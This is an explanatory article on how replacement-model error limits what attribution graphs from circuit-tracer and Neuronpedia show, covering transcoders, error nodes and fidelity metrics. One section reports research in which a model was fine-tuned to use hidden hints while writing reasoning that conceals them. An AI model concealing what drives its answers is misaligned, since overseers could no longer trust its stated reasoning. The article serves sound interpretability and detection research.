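# Replacement-model error in public attribution-graph tools: how to read the graphs

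## What the public tools draw and what they compute it from

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce a particular next word. Its nodes stand for pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the network and candidate outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node influenced the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. Two months later, a free software library, circuit-tracer, and a website, Neuronpedia, let anyone use it on their own prompts.

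Both tools compute the graph from a replacement model, a version of the language model in which some parts have been replaced with ones that are easier to interpret. Replacement-model error is any difference between this version and the original. It limits how far a reader can trust a graph, and much of it doesn't appear in the graph.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added.

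Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, a set of attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies information from it in proportion to that weight. These weights are the attention pattern. The MLP then processes each position separately, passing its vector through thousands of simple units called neurons, which activate or not depending on their input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the words "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, gives "Austin" a probability of 44% and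 the next most likely token 8%.

An attribution graph is meant to explain a number like that 44% by showing whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or had memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

### Features and transcoders

A diagram made of a model's neurons is hard to read because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

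Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed that account in October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023. The estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is nearer 90%, though thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the rise from 1.7% as a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that a neuron's main meaning will ever guarantee a complete picture of what it does. The public tools still use transcoders, but if Cammarata is right, graphs may need much less imitation, since raw neurons can already serve as nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

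A transcoder is a network that learns to predict the output of an MLP layer from its input while using only a few active units at a time. Those units are its features. Because so few are active on any one input, a feature often matches a concept that a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a city". The simplest design is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), with a separate transcoder for each layer $\ell$:

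$$a^{\ell} = f\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector that enters the MLP. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ measures how well that vector matches each feature. The function $f$, which never returns a negative number, sets most of the results to zero and gives $a^{\ell}$, the list of feature activations. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$ holds one output vector per feature. Each of these vectors is multiplied by its feature's activation, and their sum is $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the prediction of the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. The $b$ terms are constants. The list of features is much longer than the vector it comes from, often 32 times longer or more.

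In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads at one layer, but it writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ therefore collects contributions from every layer up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write this sum over strictly earlier layers. This is presumably a notation error, since it would leave the first MLP layer with only a constant.

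CLTs can produce more compact graphs. A concept that persists through ten layers tends to appear in a PLT graph as a string of near-duplicate nodes, one per layer, while a CLT can represent it with a single node. But CLTs are larger. A 16-layer model needs 16 PLT decoders, but 136 CLT decoders, one for every pair of reading and writing layers. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the designs on the small model GPT-2. CLTs generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but PLTs were not dramatically worse.

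Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder to minimise the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. Neither term depends on how the MLP computed its output. Training therefore does not penalise a transcoder for reaching the same output by a different computation, which greatly affects what a graph can show.

### From the replacement model to the graph

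The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of every MLP layer. It keeps the original's attention and runs on any prompt. But the transcoders don't fully reproduce each layer's output, and the errors accumulate because, from the second layer on, each transcoder receives an input that earlier errors have shifted away from its training data. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on only half of their test prompts.

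So the tools do not draw the graph from the replacement model as it stands. They build a corrected version of it for one prompt at a time, the local replacement model. This starts with a run of the original model on the prompt. The library keeps the attention patterns from that run, along with the denominators by which the model's normalization steps rescale each vector, and holds both fixed at those values. It also compares each MLP's true output with the transcoder's prediction. The difference is the reconstruction error,

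$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell},$$

and the library adds it back as a constant at every layer and token position.

After this correction, the local replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's, and it would do so even if the transcoders had random weights. At the first MLP layer, the corrected output is $\hat{y}^{1} + e^{1}$, which equals $y^{1}$ by the definition of $e^{1}$. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original, so its features take the same values as before and its error term adds whatever they miss. The same holds for every layer above. For example, if the true output along some direction is 10, a transcoder that predicts 7 gets a correction of 3, and a much worse one that predicts 2 gets a correction of 8. The total is 10 in both cases.

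The match is not evidence that the two models work alike. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a straight line or simple curve fitted to a function at one point. The approximation matches the function at that point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

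What the correction does buy is simplicity. With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, so the effect of one feature on the input of another is a matter of multiplication and addition. The attribution graph is a record of these effects, and it has four types of node:

- token nodes, for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens;
- feature nodes, each for one active feature at one token position;
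- error nodes, each for the reconstruction error at one layer and token position;
- output nodes, for the candidate next tokens. By default circuit-tracer takes the ten most likely, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability.

Edges run from tokens, features and error nodes to features and outputs. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

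the source's activation times a linear weight. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, whether the route stays in the residual stream or passes through the fixed attention heads. Routes by way of another feature do not count towards it, because they appear in the graph as further edges. To get the numbers, the library runs one backward pass from each target, the same operation that computes gradients in training, with all the nonlinear parts switched off. One pass gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target.

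The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any constant. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 5, and a tenth of that is unexplained. The error is a constant in the local replacement model, so its node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and readers can't trace the 0.5 further back.

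Some published descriptions of the method leave error nodes out of their list of node types. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) lists only input, feature and output nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lists only token embeddings, active features and the target logit, although it later reports two scores that measure how much of a graph traces back to error nodes. A reader who learned the method from either list would have no reason to look for error nodes.

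### The tools and what they cover

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, connected it to that site. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally".

The user specifies an original model and a set of transcoders, and the library loads them together. It then computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it to a readable size and opens it in a browser. The user can also set a feature to a chosen value and see how the original model's output changes.

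Neuronpedia users can make a graph without writing code, by typing a prompt and clicking a button. A few seconds later they have a graph with its own web address. Users made almost 5,000 graphs there within about two weeks of the release, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* by Neuronpedia's founder, Lin (2025). Lindsey and colleagues reported that the count had passed 7,000 by August 2025. Neither figure includes graphs that people computed on their own machines. The site also accepts uploads from other software, so a graph there may not have come from circuit-tracer. Researchers at Goodfire, for example, uploaded one for GPT-2.

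EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote Attribute, another library for making graphs, which supports CLTs. CLT-Forge, from a group centred on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto, trains CLTs, a compute-intensive step that has to be done before a graph can be made. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors. CLT-Forge uses circuit-tracer to make the graph itself.

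The choice of ready-made transcoders has grown a good deal since the release, but unevenly. The table shows the sets listed for version 0.5.0 of the library by the Python package index, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*. (The package there comes from a fork, a developer's separate copy of the main code, so the two lists may differ.)

| Original model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | one set, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project | two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
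| Llama-3.2 (1B) | one set | one set |
| Qwen-3 | five sizes, 0.6B to 14B | none |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | none |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | none | one set |

Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B) are the only models for which a user can graph the same prompt with both designs and check whether the interpretation changes. Since version 0.3.1, the library has worked with any model in the widely used Transformers collection if the user writes a short mapping for it (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*), but someone still has to train the transcoders.

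Neuronpedia makes graphs on demand for a shorter list of models. It began with Gemma-2 (2B), then added Qwen3-4B, at first with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Gemma 3 followed in January 2026. In April came graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with an additional type of node for attention, which *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) credits to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed about forty models, but for many of them users can only browse features, not generate graphs.

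The interface, which Hanna and colleagues took from Anthropic's original work, has four panes. The largest shows the pruned attribution graph. When the user clicks a node, the second pane shows the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most. The third shows the text passages on which the selected feature is most active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and lets the user label the feature. In the fourth, the user builds a subgraph from pinned nodes, grouping those that seem to do the same job into a labelled supernode. Neuronpedia also supplies feature labels, which a language model writes from the same passages and output tokens.

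Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page opens on a ready-made graph of the Dallas prompt, computed for Gemma-2 (2B) with PLTs. Most newcomers will therefore start with PLTs, which usually imitate the original model less well than CLTs do. Neuronpedia's *fall update* introduced a "Remix" button in November 2025 that generates a new graph from an edited prompt and, for this model, lets users switch from PLTs to CLTs.

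### Reconstruction error and a different mechanism

When the Dallas graph shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin", it can be wrong about Gemma in two quite separate ways.

One kind of error is reconstruction error, where the transcoders miss part of what an MLP layer wrote, perhaps a part that mattered for the answer. The graph puts the missing activity in an error node at a definite layer and position. The node's edges have weights like any others, so a reader can see how much of the output depends on it, but not what the missing activity consisted of or what caused it. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that readers cannot trace the important steps. Even then, readers can tell that something is missing.

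The other error is a difference in mechanism, and no node marks it. The transcoders may predict the MLP outputs correctly but by steps the original model does not take. This could easily happen under the CLT formula, because a feature that reads at layer 5 can also write to the output of layer 12. In the original model, for example, the MLP at layer 5 might write "Texas" into the residual stream, and the MLP at layer 12 might read "Texas" and write "Austin". Training could produce a single layer-5 CLT feature that supplies both "Texas" at layer 5 and "Austin" at layer 12. Both predictions would be right, so the reconstruction error would be zero and every error node would be empty. Yet the graph would have a direct edge from the layer-5 feature to "Austin", leaving out the original model's second step at layer 12. PLTs cannot skip layers like this, but within a layer they can also replace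 the MLP's method with another that gives the same result.

Transcoders with smaller reconstruction errors do not necessarily help here, because the transcoder in the example already has no reconstruction error. The difference shows only when someone perturbs the original model. Suppressing "Texas" after layer 5 would make the original model lose "Austin" as well, but in the replacement model, layer 12 would still receive "Austin" directly from the layer-5 feature. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to such perturbations, and it has to be measured separately from how well the outputs match.

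## Checking how closely the replacement model imitates the original

The error corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's, so readers have to check the quality of the transcoders separately, ideally before they open a graph. They need to know the type and size of the transcoder set, how many of its features are active on a typical token, its reconstruction error, and how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original when run without corrections.

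### Type, size and active features

Apart from the choice between PLTs and CLTs, transcoders differ mainly in their activation function $f$, which determines which features are active. ReLU keeps every positive value, JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold learned for each feature, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values. Some PLTs also have a skip connection, an extra linear map from the layer's input directly to the predicted output.

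Transcoders loaded with the wrong activation function imitate the original model badly, and the documentation doesn't always make clear which function is right. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested a public set for Llama-3.2 (1B) whose release does not state the function. The transcoder left 15% of the variation in the MLP's output unexplained with TopK, but 99% with ReLU, which is barely better than always guessing the average output. Published descriptions can also conflict. For what appear to be the same Qwen-3 transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski list JumpReLU, while Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, list ReLU.

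The table shows some of the public sets that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured on web text, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Original model | Type | Activation function | Features per layer | Active features per token at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | CLT | JumpReLU | 16,000 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | CLT | JumpReLU | 32,000 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | PLT with skip connection | TopK | 131,000 | 32 |
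| Qwen-3 (4B) | PLT | JumpReLU | 164,000 | 35 |
| Gemma-3 (4B), small | PLT | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 47 |
| Gemma-3 (4B), big | PLT | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 154 |

The last column, which papers call L0, is easy to misread. A CLT's prediction for one layer also uses features from all the layers below, so the Gemma-2 CLT's 9 features are not directly comparable with a Gemma-3 PLT's 47. If each lower layer also has about 9 active features, the CLT's prediction at this depth uses roughly 150. Ameisen and colleagues count active features across all layers, so the L0 of 88 they report for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model is not directly comparable with this column either. Counted their way, the small Gemma-3 set would have around 1,600.

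### Reconstruction error

Most papers report reconstruction error as a fraction of the variation in the MLP's output, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over many test tokens, and $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the layer's average output. A transcoder scores 0 if it is perfect, 1 if it always predicts the average, and more than 1 if it does worse than that. Explained variance is 1 minus this score.

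For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the normalized error to about 11.5% with 10 million features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features and an L0 of 235. The public CLTs have error similar to or somewhat higher than Haiku's. Draye and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for CLTs trained with CLT-Forge on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 (1B), which leaves 20% to 30% unexplained.

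Reconstruction error percentages are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Suppose an MLP's true outputs along one direction are 9, 10 and 11, and the transcoder predicts 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5. Dividing by the sum of the true outputs' squared deviations from their average, which is 2, gives an error of 25%. Dividing by the sum of the squared outputs, 302, gives less than 0.2%, even though the transcoder misses half of every deviation from the average.

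Averages over layers can also hide one bad layer, which may be the one that matters for a given prompt. If a CLT was trained on compressed activations, its explained variance depends on whether it was measured against those or the originals. CLT-Forge can store its training activations in compressed form, and Draye and colleagues put the error from their 8-bit compression at 12.5%.

### Running the replacement model without corrections

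A more demanding test is to run the replacement model without error terms and compare its predictions with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues got their 50% agreement for the 18-layer model this way. They drew prompts at random from a public text dataset, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens that almost any imitation would get right.

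The 50% agreement rate applies to prompts that pass both filters. The rate could well be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. For people who make graphs, the 50% figure is arguably more useful than a rate for ordinary text, because they tend to choose prompts like the filtered ones. The Dallas prompt, on which Gemma-2 (2B) gives the correct answer a probability of 44%, would pass both filters.

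Agreement on the top token is a crude measure. If the replacement model gave "Austin" 30% instead of 44%, it would still count as a match as long as no other token overtook it. But where two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change counts as a failure. Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution $p$ of the original with the distribution $q$ of the replacement model:

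$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models' output distributions are identical. If every token other than "Austin" is treated as a single outcome, a drop in the probability of "Austin" from 44% in the original model to 30% in the replacement model gives a KL divergence of about 0.04, and a drop from 44% to 12% gives about 0.32.

### How errors compound

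Without corrections, each layer receives the imitation's output instead of the original's. Suppose that by layer $\ell$ the residual stream has drifted from its true value $x^{\ell}$ by $\delta^{\ell}$. With PLTs, the difference between what the transcoder now writes and what the original MLP wrote is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}+\delta^{\ell}) - y^{\ell} = -e^{\ell} + \left[\hat{y}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}+\delta^{\ell}) - \hat{y}^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\right].$$

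The term $-e^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction error on the correct input. The bracketed term is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the drift. It can be large even when the drift is small, because features have thresholds. If a "Texas" feature needs an input of at least 4 to activate and normally gets 5, a drift of −1.5 switches it off, and a "say Austin" feature that depends on it may switch off too. The attention patterns also change, since the uncorrected model computes them from drifted vectors.

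Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the effect on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They used cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. PLTs trained separately for each layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when only one was in place, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were. Four separate increases of 0.13 to 0.19 would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, so much of the combined increase is probably the sum of the individual ones, with some compounding. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training compute, so the replacement model with all four PLTs predicts text less well than the original did at that early stage.

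Small errors in each layer don't guarantee a good replacement model, especially a deep one. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same point about FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator in which errors can build up over 16 layers and four denoising steps. However, with all 32 MLPs replaced, the model still produced qualitatively the same images.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoders together, on the inputs they will receive in the replacement model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with PLTs trained to match the original model's final output, and the increase in loss fell to as little as 0.32. But when the same PLTs received the original model's undistorted vectors, the increase was between 1.6 and 2.2, because the PLTs had learned to compensate for errors from earlier layers that were now absent. For PLTs trained to match the final output from undistorted vectors, the increase was as little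 as 0.18 on such vectors but about 2.9 to 3.5 once errors could propagate.

This matters because circuit-tracer computes feature activations from the original model's vectors. Transcoders that have learned to compensate could do very well on next-token agreement and still produce worse graphs. The gaps are too large to dismiss, even though Bushnaq and colleagues tested only one small model and are promoting a competing method, which splits up the model's weights instead of imitating its layers and loses 0.32 to 0.42 in all three of their tests.

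One way to check whether imitation layers compensate for each other's errors is to mix them with original layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports this test for layers trained to imitate a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The KL divergence fell steadily as more original layers were restored, as expected if each imitation layer reproduces the layer it replaces. Training without one term of the objective left the error in the internal vectors low but made the mixed models much worse.

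### The 98.7% figure for Qwen-3

The reported agreement rates for one family of public transcoders are far higher than Anthropic's 50%. Mao and colleagues, who studied how language-model agents store and retrieve memories, report that the replacement model for Qwen-3 (0.6B) agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.0004. Agreement was 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models and 98.7% for the 14B model.

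Part of the gap must come from the prompts. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks, so 98.7% is 148 out of 150, and the difference between the model sizes is two prompts. Each prompt breaks off partway through a line of structured data, where few continuations make sense. In one task, the model only has to choose among four commands: add, update, delete or none. The KL divergence covers the 100 highest-scoring tokens at the single position where the prompt breaks off. Anthropic's filter, by contrast, removed the easy cases.

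Easy prompts probably don't fully explain the close match. A KL divergence of 0.0004 is 500 times smaller than the best result that Lindsey and colleagues report for their fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders. For the 0.6B and 14B models, the sets with fewer active features also did at least as well as the others, which is odd because fewer features usually means a worse imitation. Mao and colleagues do not say whether they left out the error corrections for this test. Keeping them in would have guaranteed a near-perfect match.

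They found no detectable circuit for two of the three tasks in the 0.6B model, and they take the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. Readers can't rely on this conclusion unless they know that the corrections were off.

It is safest for readers to measure agreement themselves, using prompts like the one to be graphed and turning the corrections off. Fifty prompts is a small sample for this, since an agreement rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It also helps to run the uncorrected replacement model on the exact prompt. If it no longer predicts "Austin", the transcoders alone can't account for the answer the graph is supposed to explain.

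### When reconstruction and imitation come apart

Fine-tuning can make a replacement model imitate the original more closely while making its graphs slightly less complete. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned PLTs with skip connections for GPT-2, with all the transcoders in place at once and no error terms. They trained them to reduce both the KL divergence from the original model and the reconstruction error, weighted equally. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23). But the replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence starts at input tokens rather than error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

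Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more weight on reconstruction error might have helped, but they did not pursue this. Another possible explanation is compensation of the kind Bushnaq and colleagues describe, since this fine-tuning also rewards transcoders for cancelling each other's errors. If so, the effect was mild, because reconstruction of the original's outputs became only slightly worse.

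Skip connections lower the reconstruction error of PLTs, but on GPT-2 they did not raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues think that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. This improves the measured reconstruction, but the replacement score counts only the part that comes from features. On Llama-3.2 (1B), skip connections did help overall. For transcoders of the same design, reconstruction error and replacement score were closely correlated, so reconstruction error is a reasonable way to choose between two sets of the same type but a poor way to choose between types. Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

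### Neurons in disguise

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski questioned whether transcoders imitate a model any better than its own neurons do. Piotrowski also co-wrote circuit-tracer, which relies on transcoders.

The models they studied have gated MLPs, in which the activation of neuron $i$ is a product,

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different linear readings of the layer's input and $\sigma$ is a smooth threshold function. Strong activations can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of $u_i$, and each sign goes with its own input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron as two features. On each token they keep only the strongest few dozen, and set the rest to zero. What remains is a sparsified MLP, which works like a narrow transcoder that nobody had to train.

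On its own, it imitates the original poorly, with an FVU above 1 for Gemma-3 (4B). After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map per layer to correct the output, its KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but its reconstruction error remained substantially higher than theirs. More elaborate corrections reduced the reconstruction error further but did not change the KL divergence. Other models showed the same pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

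That seems right, but the comparison slightly favored the neurons. They trained the linear maps partly to lower the KL divergence, but did not fine-tune the public transcoders in this way. The GPT-2 experiment shows that such fine-tuning can cut a transcoder's KL divergence by about 40%, so some of the neurons' lead may come from the training. Graphs made from neurons also had worse (lower) replacement scores than those from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders at between 10 and 100 active features per token, though not lower than those from TopK transcoders.

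The paper's other main finding is that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In the small Gemma Scope sets for Gemma-3, two-thirds of the way through the model, neuron features made up 5.9% of features for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. Because they are active far more often than other features, they accounted for 58% and 83% of feature activations, respectively. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every public set tested except one, for Llama-3.2 (1B), where they made up about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

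Neuron features also seem to account for most of what the transcoder gets right. One test compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to very small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern. The full transcoder for one layer of Gemma-3 (4B) scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05. In Llama-3.1 (8B), removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

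The paper goes further and claims that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original MLP. The evidence for this is stronger for TopK transcoders than for JumpReLU ones. If a feature reflects something real, it should recur when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Among TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, about 21,000 features recurred and 14,000 were neuron features, with a large overlap. Among JumpReLU transcoders of the same size, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so most of the recurring features match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these unexplained, which is a serious gap in the argument because most of the public sets use JumpReLU.

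Transcoder features also detect common word pairs, such as "social security", much more reliably than single neurons do. The best-matching Gemma Scope feature was most active on text containing the exact pair in 75.6% of cases, while this almost never happened for single neurons in the same model. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret at lower activations.

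A node in the later layers is therefore more trustworthy if it matches a neuron, which anyone with the model's weights can check. A node that matches none isn't necessarily wrong. Nearly all of this evidence concerns PLTs on base models, and the result on small input changes doesn't extend to the larger interventions people use to test a graph. In a preliminary look at the two public CLTs for Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B), the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

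### Transcoders trained on a different version of the model

All of these figures apply to the model that the transcoders were trained on. People often want to study a fine-tuned version that has no transcoders of its own, and may be tempted to use the original model's. The dimensions match and the software runs, but you can't detect the mismatch from the prediction because of the error corrections.

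In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma-3 (1B) to use hints hidden in multiple-choice questions while making up plausible reasoning that never mentions them. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without. They then deliberately applied CLTs trained on the unmodified model to the fine-tuned one, reasoning that any new reconstruction failure must point to something the fine-tuning had added.

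The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt tested. But the hint-related part of the change was about ten times smaller than the total change, and the CLTs could not distinguish it from harmless changes in answer format. The pattern of failures was also almost identical for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. A format change that affects both kinds of prompt equally would produce the same correlation, which weakens Singhal and Kumar's conclusion that the model had learned a general way of concealing hints.

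A high reconstruction error on a fine-tuned model therefore shows that something has changed, and roughly where, but not what. When a user borrows transcoders in this way, the measured error also includes the error they already had on the original model. Measuring both models on the same prompts separates the two. Transcoders for the exact version under study are a better choice where they exist, as they do for both the base and instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models.

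A good score on the right model is still not enough if your prompt is a different kind of text from the training data. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, because the model had been trained on both. Draye and colleagues trained theirs for Llama-3.2 (1B) on 300 million tokens of web text, so its explained variance may be a poor guide to how well it would imitate the model on a chat transcript or code.

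## Reading error nodes and the scores built on them

The transcoders' average performance on test text is only a rough guide to how well they did on a particular prompt. The error nodes in that prompt's graph show the layers and positions where the transcoders missed some of the model's activity, and how strongly the missing activity affected the output. The tools also summarize the error nodes in two numbers, the replacement score and the completeness score.

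### What an error node stands for

An error node represents the reconstruction error $e^{\ell}$ at one layer and one token position, which is the part of the MLP's true output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. With a CLT, features in lower layers also contribute to the reconstruction, so the error is what remains after adding their contributions to those of the layer's own features. Gemma-2 (2B) has 26 layers, so a prompt of 11 tokens gives 286 error nodes before pruning.

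The edges out of an error node work like those out of a feature. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, a node's direct effect on a target is its output vector multiplied by a gradient. A feature's output vector is its decoder vector times its activation, while an error node's output vector is simply $e^{\ell}$. The edge from an error node $r$ to a target $t$ therefore has the weight

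$$A_{r\to t} = (e^{\ell})^{\top} g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the residual stream at the point where the error enters, with the nonlinear parts switched off as before.

Error nodes have no incoming edges because the library treats each error as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". But the error has causes in the original model, because the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction both depend on the layer's input. A different prompt would therefore produce a different error, and the missing activity may well depend on the features the reader is interested in.

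Error nodes can't have useful labels either. People can label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, because the feature writes in the same direction on every prompt. This doesn't work for an error vector, which is specific to one prompt. The layer 12 errors on "Dallas" and on the last word of some other prompt may have nothing in common except the layer. An error vector can also be a mixture, because it contains everything the transcoder missed at that point. A reader can still see which nodes it influences. If an error node has a strong positive edge to "Austin" and weak edges to the other candidate outputs, it presumably contains something that favours Austin in particular.

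Early transcoder graphs often left out error nodes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) assumes zero transcoder error when it shows that each node's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its incoming edges. It mentions error nodes as an optional addition, following Samuel Marks and colleagues, who used them in a related method. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) adapts the same algorithm, and its graphs contain only tokens, features and outputs. A graph without error nodes may look cleaner than a circuit-tracer graph for the same prompt, but its transcoders still have reconstruction errors that the graph doesn't show.

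### Where a path ends

In the public interface, error nodes appear among the features, at their own layer and position. The easiest way to identify one is to click on it. The second pane then lists nodes that it affects but none that affect it, and the third pane shows no example passages, because the interface supplies those only for features. Token nodes have no inputs either, but each stands for a visible piece of the prompt, so a path traced back to a token ends at something the reader can understand, unlike a path traced back to an error node.

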